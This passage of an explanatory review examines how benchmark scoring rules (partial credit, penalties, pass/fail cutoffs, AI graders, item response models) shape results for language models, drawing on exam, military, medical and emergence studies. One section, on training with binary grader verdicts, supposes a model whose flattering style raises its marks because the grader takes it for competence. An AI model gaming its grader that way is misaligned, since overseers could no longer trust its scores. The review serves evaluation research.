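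In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turned these exams into a benchmark called THPT-Ladder. It has 632 true/false, multiple-choice and short-answer items from 21 exams from 2025 and 2026, covering 11 subjects, with the official answer keys. Eight models, three of them open-weight, answered the items one at a time in Vietnamese. Vietnam's education ministry publishes how many candidates got each mark, so the researchers could rank a model among the people who sat the same exam.

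They measure how much less the official scheme gives than proportional credit would. If a model gets $a_q$ statements right on question $q$, and there are $Q$ questions, the average *shortfall* is

$$\text{SF} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\bigl(0.25\,a_q - f(a_q)\bigr), \qquad f = (0,\ 0.10,\ 0.25,\ 0.50,\ 1.00).$$

A question adds nothing to the sum if the model gets all four statements right or all four wrong. It adds 0.15 for one right, and 0.25 for two or three.

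| Model | Share of statements right | Official points per question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.973 | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.935 | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.896 | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.842 | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.756 | 0.597 | 0.159 |

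The shortfall tends to grow as accuracy falls, but it also depends on how the errors are spread across questions. GPT-5.5 got fewer statements right than Claude Opus 5 but had a smaller shortfall. The first error on a question loses 0.50 points, the second 0.25, the third 0.15 and the fourth 0.10, so four errors on one question lose 1 point, while four errors on separate questions lose 2. At Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy, the official mark could be anywhere from 0.869 to 0.932 per question, depending only on where the errors fell. Its mark was 0.881, near the bottom of that range, because its errors were widely scattered.

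This was enough to put Claude about a quarter of a point behind Qwen3.5-27B over 84 questions, even though Claude got about three more statements right out of 336. Both margins are tiny, so the reversal shows that the marking scheme can decide a close comparison, but it is weak evidence of which model is better. All-or-nothing scoring would be harsher still. Qwen3.5-27B got all four statements right on 81.0% of the questions, so it would score 0.810, compared with 0.884 under the official scheme and 0.926 with proportional credit.

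On the 2025 History exam, the official mark puts Qwen3.5-27B at the 77th percentile of 481,293 candidates. With proportional credit, its mark would have been at the 90th. But the candidates' marks all come from the official scheme, so the 13-point gain comes from marking the model one way and the people another. If the ministry used proportional credit for everyone, many candidates would gain too, and the model's percentile might change very little.

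The 2026 Biology exam shows how much the scoring rule can matter when there are only a few questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B with a fixed answer of "true, true, false, false" to every question. Both got 11 of the 16 statements right.

| | Statements right on each question | Proportional credit | Official marks | Questions fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.75 | 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75 | 0 |
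| Fixed string | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 2.75 | 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 2.35 | 2 |

Proportional credit gives the two the same score, while the official scheme and all-or-nothing scoring both give the string a higher one, even though it was produced without any knowledge of biology. The string scored well because its pattern happened to be the correct answer to two of the four questions. A convex scheme gives disproportionate credit for completely correct answers, and over four questions luck can produce as many of those as knowledge does.

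Guessing is less effective over many questions. A candidate who flips a coin for each statement has 16 equally likely outcomes, of which 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 give zero to four right answers. The expected official mark is

$$\frac{1(0) + 4(0.10) + 6(0.25) + 4(0.50) + 1(1.00)}{16} = \frac{4.90}{16} \approx 0.306 .$$

The same candidate would average 0.5 with proportional credit and 0.0625 under all-or-nothing scoring. Random guessing on a whole exam, including the other kinds of question, earns from 19.75% of the points in Mathematics to 27.25% in the five subjects whose exams have 24 multiple-choice and four true/false questions. A single "better than chance" threshold would therefore be wrong for some subjects.

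Nguyen and colleagues chose the fixed string for each exam using only the answer keys of the other 19 exams with true/false questions. It earned between 1.1 and 2.4 of the 4 available points and beat the coin-flipper's expected mark on 18 of the 20 exams. The pattern is the right answer to 14.5% of the questions, compared with 6.25% in a balanced key. In Mathematics, the first statement was true in all 96 questions they checked across the different versions of the exams. A low score on these questions may therefore require no knowledge of the subject, even if it is above the coin-flipper's 0.306.

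### Marks that punish errors

Leaving a fact out of a military plan makes the plan incomplete, but presenting a rumor as fact may send people to the wrong place. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) penalizes errors of the second kind. Twenty models each read ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and wrote a brief setting out the problem for the planners of the response. Experts wrote 1,257 rubric items for ten such crises. Most are requirements with weights of 9, 5 or 2, but 157 are specific errors that subtract 5 or 9 points. For example, a brief on one crisis would lose 9 points if it treated an attack as the confirmed work of an Iranian proxy when the intelligence summary gave only moderate confidence.

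The score follows the penalty formula above. In an example with requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 and an error that costs 9:

- A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the error scores 14/16, or 0.875.
- A brief that meets all three but makes the error scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44.
- A brief that meets none and makes the error scores −9/16, or −0.56.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't raise negative scores to zero, because that would hide errors the penalties are meant to catch. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first with 0.574. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed errors, 3.1 per brief, and came fifth with 0.485, ahead of Kimi K3 with 0.481. Kimi K3 met slightly more of the requirements but made 5.0 errors per brief. By a rough calculation from the weights, penalties lowered Kimi K3's score by about 0.05 and GPT-6 Astra's by about 0.03, enough to put GPT-6 Astra ahead. With only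 ten scenarios, though, the scores are uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the two models are effectively tied.

Penalties in medicine can be smaller and still have a large effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. In scoring clinical decisions, they give each criterion a mark $g_c$ of 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 if it omits it, and −0.5 if it gets it wrong. The total always stays between 0 and 100:

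$$\text{score} = \min\left(100,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{100}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} g_c\right)\right), \qquad g_c \in \{1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5\}.$$

A response that meets two of four criteria and omits the other two scores 50. If it gets the other two wrong instead, it scores 25. Proportional credit would give 50 in both cases.

The effect of the penalty depends on the kind of decision. When the models had to choose which investigations a patient needed, they omitted 33.4% of the decision criteria and got only 0.3% wrong. When they had to determine how far the cancer had spread, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. The penalty took roughly 24 points off the average score for the second task, before the floor at zero, and almost nothing off the first. The second task would have been the models' weakest even without the penalty, since they omitted or got wrong about half its criteria. With the penalty,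 their average scores on that task ranged from 8.9 to 56.0.

With the floor, a response that gets every criterion wrong scores 0, the same as an empty one, although a doctor would much rather receive the empty one. Without it, a response can score higher by leaving out a doubtful claim than by getting it wrong, even when the rest of the response is poor.

### What partial credit reveals

Partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. In the marking guide that Gonzalez and colleagues gave their experts, 0.75 means a nearly correct proof with one small, isolated error, 0.25 means severe flaws, and 0 means a completely wrong or missing proof. All three count as failures in the pass rate. In mathematical analysis, models often averaged about 0.88 but had lower pass rates, because many proofs were marked 0.75. A mathematician who could repair one bad step would want to know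 which failed proofs were nearly correct. So would someone training a model, because a reward based only on complete success is the same for a nearly correct proof as for a nonsensical one.

Partial credit also shows differences between models when few or no attempts pass. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that every brief in MA-Bench lacked at least two fifths of the points a planning staff would need. If a pass required all of them, all twenty models would score zero, but with partial credit their scores range from 0.302 to 0.574. Partial credit also shows where the models fall short. They met 58.1% of requirements stated outright in a single document, 49.0% of those that combined several facts, and 33.4% of those that required an inference. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a partial-credit score for APPS for much the same reason. Finer scores can also make it easier to detect a real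 difference with a limited number of items.

A higher partial-credit score may not mean that a model is closer to being useful. A model that improves from meeting three of a task's ten requirements to meeting six still fails the task. The value of the improvement depends on what a person can do with work that meets six requirements, and on whether the remaining four are harder to meet. The results by type of requirement suggest that in military planning the remaining requirements are often harder.

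### Objections to partial credit

Many of the proofs marked 0.75 contain a subtle but fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence, so they don't prove the statement. Someone who needs the theorem and can't fill the gap can't use them, and an average that includes their 0.75s overstates how much the model has proved. A benchmark can reduce the credit for incomplete work without removing it, as Vietnam's convex scheme does, or give zero to any attempt that misses a critical requirement. Giving zero is better when a particular omission ruins the result, because convex credit depends only on how many requirements are met, not which ones.

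The weights may also be arbitrary. No calculation shows that a critical point in a military brief is worth 9 and a useful nuance 2. The weights hardly affected the ranking, though, when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ranked the twenty models by weighted score and by the plain share of items correct. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order, and only neighboring models changed places. This is because each scenario has about 126 items, and models that do well on the important ones tend to do well on the rest. But in a rubric with only two or three criteria, changing one weight can change most of the mark.

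Equal weights have the same problem, because they depend on how someone divides the work into requirements. MA-Bench splits an instruction to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" into two items, so the instruction counts twice under proportional credit. Such splits don't change all-or-nothing scores, but an answer with one omission gets the same zero as a blank answer.

Partial credit can also reward length, because a long answer that mentions everything has more chances to meet a requirement, whether or not it is a better answer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues limited briefs to 3,000 words partly for this reason. The correlation between a model's score and the length of its briefs was 0.70 without the limit and 0.26 with it. Removing the limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078 and GPT-5.4's by 0.123. Some of this gain is real, since a longer brief can hold more relevant content,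 but a commander has limited time to read it.

Penalizing errors reduces the points a model can gain from indiscriminate answers, provided that the rubric lists the right errors. Reporting separate scores also helps. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a checklist of what to cover, the average score for clinical decisions rose for 28 of the 30 models, but the average score for faithfulness to the patient's record fell for 28 of the 30. One response added useful detail about treatment side effects but also stated as fact that the patient had an inflamed esophagus, which nobody had confirmed. Combining the scores might have made this response look like an improvement.

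### When graders disagree

Marking requirements one by one gives graders more to disagree about, and experts often disagree. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four qualified military planners to mark the same 190 combinations of brief and rubric item. The planners split two against two on 26. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the other 164 combinations, the AI grader matched the planners' majority 78.0% of the time, and its agreement with that majority was 0.54 on a similar measure.

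Agreement was lowest on the penalties. On 22 items about the most serious errors, the planners' majority found that the brief had avoided the error in 91% of cases, compared with 55% for the AI grader, and kappa between them was 0.21. A wrong verdict on one of these items takes as many points from a brief as missing one of the most important requirements. Confusing wording caused some of the disagreement, because a "pass" on a negative item meant that the brief *had* made the error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected thirteen reversed items before they scored the benchmark, but they still list the lower agreement on penalties as a limitation.

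Finer marks may also be harder to agree on. In the cancer study, three doctors marked 108 responses that the AI grader had also marked. The doctors and the AI grader agreed on 91.2% of the safety criteria and 84.8% of the criteria about faithfulness to the record, both of which had only two possible marks, met and not met. On the three kinds of criteria with four possible marks, they agreed between 69.0% and 77.7% of the time, and the doctors agreed with one another only slightly more often. This comparison favors the yes-or-no criteria, since two graders are more likely to agree by chance when there are only two choices. The criteria also cover different things, and deciding whether the evidence supports a diagnosis is harder than spotting a forbidden recommendation.

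Combining the verdicts on individual criteria into a single pass or fail can magnify the effect of a grading mistake, and it doesn't remove the disagreement over those verdicts. Suppose an answer meets all six of its criteria, and a grader wrongly rejects each one 5% of the time, independently. With proportional credit, the answer scores 0.95 on average. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it passes only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the time.

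A grader that is equally lenient or strict with every model changes the scores but mostly preserves the ranking. Guo and colleagues had three AI graders mark the same answers from five models. The graders agreed on more than 95% of the criteria and ranked the models in the same order, although one gave scores about 2.4 points lower than the others. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, found larger differences between five AI graders on 820 reasoning problems, most of which are graded with rubrics (the median rubric has six criteria). The model rankings from different graders had an average correlation of 0.996, but the graders differed in leniency by up to 8.2 points, so scores from different graders shouldn't go into the same table without an adjustment. Patel and colleagues adjust scores by estimating how lenient each grader is.

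Their formula also lets a grader's doubt affect the mark. For each criterion, the grader gives a score $s_c$ and a confidence $q_c$, both between 0 and 1, and the mark for the answer is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} s_c\,q_c .$$

If the grader is 80% confident that an answer fully meets a criterion, the answer earns 0.8 for it, but if the grader is 80% confident that the answer misses it completely, the answer earns 0, just as it would if the grader were certain. Doubt can therefore lower a mark but never raise it, and a correct answer may lose points just because it is hard to check.

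Leniency is a greater problem when a grader accepts bad work that looks good. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven AI models mark the proofs their experts had marked. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. It passed 74.8% of the proofs the experts had failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which they consider the strongest grader of the seven, passed 38.0% of the failed proofs. Two of the graders gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation, but notation density explained less than 3% of the variation in their marks.

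Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether intermediate marks were making graders lenient, since a grader that is unsure about a proof can give it a generous mark like 0.9. When asked for a simple pass or fail instead, the lenient graders still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. In other runs, where the graders could write out an analysis, they often identified a substantial flaw but then passed the proof or gave it too high a mark.

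## What a pass/fail cutoff discards

Some graders give a score between 0 and 1, and the benchmark then counts the item as a pass if the score reaches a *cutoff*. Moving the cutoff can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X scores 0.8 on every item, while model Y scores 1.0 on half of the items and 0.4 on the other half. X passes every item at a cutoff of 0.7 but none at 0.9, while Y passes half of them at either cutoff.

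| Cutoff | Model X passes | Model Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 50% |

Model X leads model Y by 50 points when the cutoff is 0.75 and trails by 50 points when it is 0.9. Without a cutoff, X averages 0.8 and Y averages 0.7.

The average score takes every possible cutoff into account. If $R(t)$ is the pass rate with a cutoff of $t$, then

$$\text{average score} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt .$$

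X passes every item at cutoffs up to 0.8 and none above that, so its average pass rate across cutoffs from 0 to 1 is 0.8. Y passes every item at cutoffs up to 0.4 and half of them at cutoffs from 0.4 to 1, so its average is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A published pass rate covers only one cutoff, and readers can't work out the rates at other cutoffs from it. In QEDBENCH, for example, lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.75 would have passed all the proofs marked 0.75.

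### The cost of splitting a graded score

Even when a cutoff leaves the ranking alone, it makes real differences harder to detect. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the loss for measures that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose a graded score has a correlation of $r$ with some other measure, such as a second test. If a researcher replaces the score with 0 below the cutoff and 1 above it, the correlation falls to $e \times r$, where

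$$e = \frac{h}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases on one side of the cutoff, and $h$ is the height of the standard normal curve there. For a split at the median, $h$ is 0.399 and $p$ is 0.5, so $e$ is about 0.80. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it falls to about 64% of what it was. Making up for this loss requires about 1/0.637, or 1.57, times as many cases. In one of Cohen's examples, detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability requires 84 cases with the full scores and 133 after a median split.

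| Distance of cutoff from median, in standard deviations | Cases on the smaller side | Correlation kept | Variance explained, as a share of the original | Sample needed for equal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 16% | 0.66 | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 3.7 times |

A cutoff far from the median usually discards more information because few attempts score close to it. If a new version of a model scores slightly higher on every item, only the attempts that were just below the cutoff change from fail to pass. With normally distributed scores, a cutoff one standard deviation from the median has 39% fewer attempts near it than a cutoff at the median. The random variation in the pass rate shrinks by only 27%, so the improvement is harder to detect. On a hard benchmark where 7% of attempts pass, pass/fail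 scoring would need almost four times as many items as full scores to detect the same improvement.

Real scores are never exactly normal, and Cohen estimates that the share kept could be 1% to 15% higher in practice. Losing information to a cutoff is also common in medicine. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study of 21,435 clinical trials that he wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. About two thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. Those trials had more patients on average than the others, but larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Some of their outcomes, such as death, must have been binary by nature, so cutoffs can't explain the whole difference.

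### Evidence from language models

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured what a cutoff discards when comparing two versions of a language model. Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, and need to know whether this has made it worse. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two compressed versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by how closely its wording matched any of the correct reference answers. The original averaged 59.2%, the 8-bit version 58.2% and the 4-bit version 55.3%.

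They then calculated a p-value for each drop, which is the probability of seeing one at least that large if compression had done no harm. They did this in three ways:

- *Full scores:* they took the difference between the two versions on each question, flipped the signs at random many times, and counted how often the average was at least as large as the real drop.
- *Scores cut at 0.5:* they counted the questions that only the original passed and those that only the compressed version passed. If compression does no harm, these should divide like coin flips.
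- *Win rates:* they counted how often each version scored higher, ignoring the margin.

| Compressed version | Full scores | Cut at 0.5 | Win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 8-bit | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |

The full scores give overwhelming evidence that the 4-bit version is worse, while the pass/fail scores give a p-value barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. The cutoff also makes a four-point drop look about as doubtful as a one-point drop. Win rates work almost as well as full scores for the 8-bit version but much less well for the 4-bit one. This could be because the 4-bit version's losses are much larger than its wins, since a win rate counts 0.9 against 0.1 the same as 0.60 against 0.59.

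This loss is larger than Cohen's 36%, probably because the questions are paired. The same questions are hard for both versions, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation between questions. After a cutoff, only questions that one version passes and the other fails affect the comparison, and many of those splits are due to chance. If the two versions' scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, a median split would keep about 22% of the effective sample, compared with 64% if the scores were unrelated.

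The statistical method didn't cause the difference. Kübler and colleagues got nearly the same p-value from the sign-flipping test (0.219) and the coin-flip test (0.220) on data that were binary from the start. Still, the TruthfulQA comparison covers only two compressed models on one benchmark, and p-values vary a lot from sample to sample.

Graded scores can also give an equally precise average from fewer attempts. If scores between 0 and 1 have a mean of $m$, their variance is at most $m(1-m)$, a maximum reached only when every score is 0 or 1. Binary scores with a mean of 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.5. Graded scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 would need only about a sixth as many attempts for the same precision.

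In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested this with software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation early. It usually stops when the 97% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) is narrower than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end, each with about 2,000 attempts, and recorded where the software would have stopped. Three evaluations used binary scores, three ordinal scores (whole grades from 0 to 10) and three continuous scores.

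| Type of score | Average share of attempts saved | Range | Average difference from the full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 73.3% | 59–84% | 0.006 |
| Ordinal | 75.0% | 57–92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 95.1% | 93–97% | 0.011 |

Continuous scores needed between 54 and 142 attempts, while binary scores needed roughly 530 on average. Pilditch concludes that evaluators who want to save computing power should prefer graded scores where the task allows them. But the experiment can't show how much of the saving comes from the type of score, because the binary evaluations used mathematics and multiple-choice questions with two GPT models, whereas the graded ones used writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ordinal scores, the software also estimated the most common grade instead of the average and used a different stopping rule. The continuous evaluations stopped before the model had attempted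 all 200 items in the benchmark.

An interval of 0.05 may also be less useful on a graded scale. If two models differ by 20 points in pass rate but only 4 points in average score, separating them by average score requires a narrower interval. Cohen's calculation accounts for this by comparing the size of an effect with the spread of the scores, and it gives a much smaller advantage than Pilditch found.

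### Changes that leave every verdict the same

Pass or fail can also hide changes in quality completely, however many attempts there are. This matters when developers use an AI grader's verdicts as rewards to train a model. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a comparison between a hidden score $S$ and a cutoff $\tau$, and considers what happens if every score moves away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance from it:

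$$S' = \tau + d\,(S-\tau), \qquad d > 0 .$$

Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and three answers score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying each score's distance from the cutoff by $d = 1.5$ changes the scores to 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30. The best answer has improved and the other two have got worse, but there is still one pass and two fails. If $d$ is between 0 and 1, the scores move towards the cutoff, and again no verdict changes.

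A middle grade can reveal the change. If answers between 0.35 and 0.6 count as "partly met", the last answer falls from "partly met" to "not met". More generally, if hidden scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the pass rate at cutoff $\tau$ depends only on $(\mu-\tau)/\sigma$, so doubling both $\mu-\tau$ and $\sigma$ leaves it unchanged. A second cutoff gives a second ratio, and only one combination of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fits both. Under these assumptions, three grades are enough to detect any such stretch if the cutoffs stay fixed.

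Cole checked this with a small Qwen model being trained on mathematics and science problems, while a larger Qwen model marked its answers on seven criteria. Each mark was 0, 0.5 or 1, and only 1 counted as a pass. Cole used the early marks to estimate the hidden scores, then stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. In all 14 cases (seven criteria on each of two benchmarks), the distribution of binary verdicts stayed exactly the same, as it mathematically must, while the distribution of three-grade marks changed. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the test is given both distributions in advance, whereas a real monitor would have to estimate them.

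Changes within a grade still don't show up, such as the fall from 0.5 to 0.45 in the example above. Nor can an evaluator distinguish a real improvement from another change that raises the scores on all criteria in the same pattern. A flattering style might do this if the grader took it for competence. Cole constructed a case in which two versions of a model received identical distributions of grades although their implied accuracy differed by about 18 percentage points. An evaluator couldn't tell them apart even with continuous scores and would need outside evidence, such as a check against the correct answers.

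It is unclear how often training produces changes like these. Cole created the stretches artificially, and four searches through the model's outputs found no natural example of a harmful change that the verdicts missed entirely. The statistical model also fitted the mathematics and science data only approximately, and it failed on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

### Estimating ability from graded answers

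Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, has long used hidden scores and cutoffs to estimate ability. In an *item response model*, each test-taker has an ability $\theta$, each item has a difficulty $b$, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version, the Rasch model:

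$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta-b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher passes 73% of the time. The two-parameter model replaces $\theta-b$ with $a(\theta-b)$, where the *discrimination* $a$ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A wrong answer therefore gives more information about ability when the item has high discrimination.

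The graded response model extends this to several grades. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies it to AI graders, derives it from a continuous impression that includes some random noise. A series of rising thresholds $b_1 < b_2 < \dots$ divides this impression into grades, so that

$$P(\text{grade } k \text{ or higher}) = \sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b_k)\bigr) .$$

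The chance of getting exactly grade $k$ is the chance of reaching $k$ minus the chance of reaching $k+1$. With only one threshold, this reduces to the two-parameter model.

How much extra grades help depends on the model's ability. Statisticians measure what an item contributes to the ability estimate by its *information* $I(\theta)$, and the standard error of the estimate is one over the square root of the total information. For a binary item, the information is $a^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of a pass and $a$ measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. It is highest when a pass and a fail are equally likely.

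Extra grades mostly widen the range of models that an item can measure. An item with a discrimination of 2 and a cutoff at ability 0 provides little information (0.07) about a model with an ability of 2, because the model passes it 98% of the time. Adding a higher grade with a threshold at 2 raises the information to about 1.02. With a hundred such items, the standard error of the model's ability would fall from 0.38 to 0.10. For a model with an ability of 0, the new grade raises the information by less than 2%, because the original cutoff was already at that model's ability.

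*CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that a binary item's information, summed over all ability levels, is $a$, while an item with $L$ grades can have up to $(L-1)a$. Reaching that maximum requires well-separated thresholds and meaningful grades. *CalibratedRubric* couldn't test this advantage because its benchmarks had no graded answers.

According to *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), methods for choosing informative items for language models had also assumed binary results. The paper extends them to continuous scores. Which wrong option a test-taker chooses can be informative too, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 1972 model that uses this information.

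### When little is lost

A cutoff discards little information if nearly all the scores are already close to 0 or 1. It may even help if the middle grades are mostly noise, for instance because graders can't agree on them. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examined this with simulated ratings of how well patients respond to lithium. When the ratings were equally reliable along the whole scale, the full scores had more statistical power than binary ones, though the advantage shrank as noise increased. When reliability was uneven, a cutoff towards one end of the scale had more power than either the full scores or a split in the middle. This benefit depends on knowing which part of the scale is reliable, because a cutoff in the wrong place would discard reliable information along with the noise.

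A binary score is also appropriate when all that matters is whether an agent meets a minimum standard, because its average score can be misleading. One commenter on van Zwet's post describes two groups with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2. With a cutoff half a unit below the average, 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall short. Someone who needs every piece of work to meet the standard should prefer the first group, but the averages would show no difference.

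Graded data can still support a binary decision, however. Another commenter points out that a track coach either selects a runner or doesn't, but still measures the runner's time. An evaluator who keeps the graded scores can later calculate the pass rate at any cutoff, including one that a new user of the benchmark needs.

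## Sudden jumps in measured ability

All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. On some tests, small models score close to zero, models several times larger score little better, and an even larger model gets most items right. Researchers have debated since 2022 whether the largest model has gained a new ability or whether gradual improvement has only just begun to show in the score.

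### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph of performance against model size, the curve stays near random guessing and then climbs well above it. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not predict the climb.

The examples come from early large models, whose size researchers measured partly in parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns in training. On short arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. On Word in Context, a test of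 word meanings, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example to learn from, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and 540 billion parameters.

The dispute still matters even though leading models now add three-digit numbers easily. If useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones can too, and developers can't rule them out by testing a smaller model first.

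### How steady improvement produces a steep curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule could produce such a curve on its own. Their argument starts from the premise that per-token accuracy improves smoothly with size. A model's *loss* on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token, and average loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. For a model with $N$ parameters, they use this curve as an illustration:

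$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha < 0, \qquad p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)} .$$

The other premise is that exact match, a pass condition under which the answer must equal the reference, requires every token to be right. For an answer of $L$ tokens with independent errors, the product rule gives

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p) .$$

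It follows that exact match can rise steeply although nothing abrupt has happened to the model. For a 20-token answer:

| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

For a 20-token answer with independent errors, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 cuts the expected number of wrong tokens from 10 to 4 but adds only about one percentage point to exact match. Exact match then rises from about 12% to about 82% as per-token accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.99, although the expected number of wrong tokens falls only from 2.0 to 0.2.

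A well-known jump in three-digit addition fits this account fairly well. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each score is the probability of producing the whole answer, the total loss on the answer falls from 4.6 to 2.5 to 0.22. Each doubling in size divided the loss by about 1.7 between the first two models and about 1.9 between the last two, so an almost constant rate of improvement could have produced all three scores. However, three points are too few to establish a trend, and the formula doesn't explain why loss on addition should fall that fast.

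Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, so the formula is only an approximation. It also doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single letter. On these questions, the steepness comes from a cutoff, because the model scores 1 as soon as the right option becomes the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of model size until it crosses the cutoff.

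### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply at the largest size. They then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. On that measure, performance improved much more smoothly with model size.

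They also generated more test problems. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times in ten, so a small test can make a weak model look incapable. With more problems, all four models scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo next examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If a jump reflects a new ability, it should appear under any reasonable metric, but possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the jumps in a list that another researcher had compiled by hand. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replaced multiple-choice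 accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

This is the weakest of the three tests. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. Berti and colleagues also object to how the paper identified jumps. The paper divided the total gain across model sizes by the typical gain from one size to the next, and counted a jump only when this ratio was above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. The LaMDA comparison covered only three tasks, one of which hadn't jumped under the original metric either.

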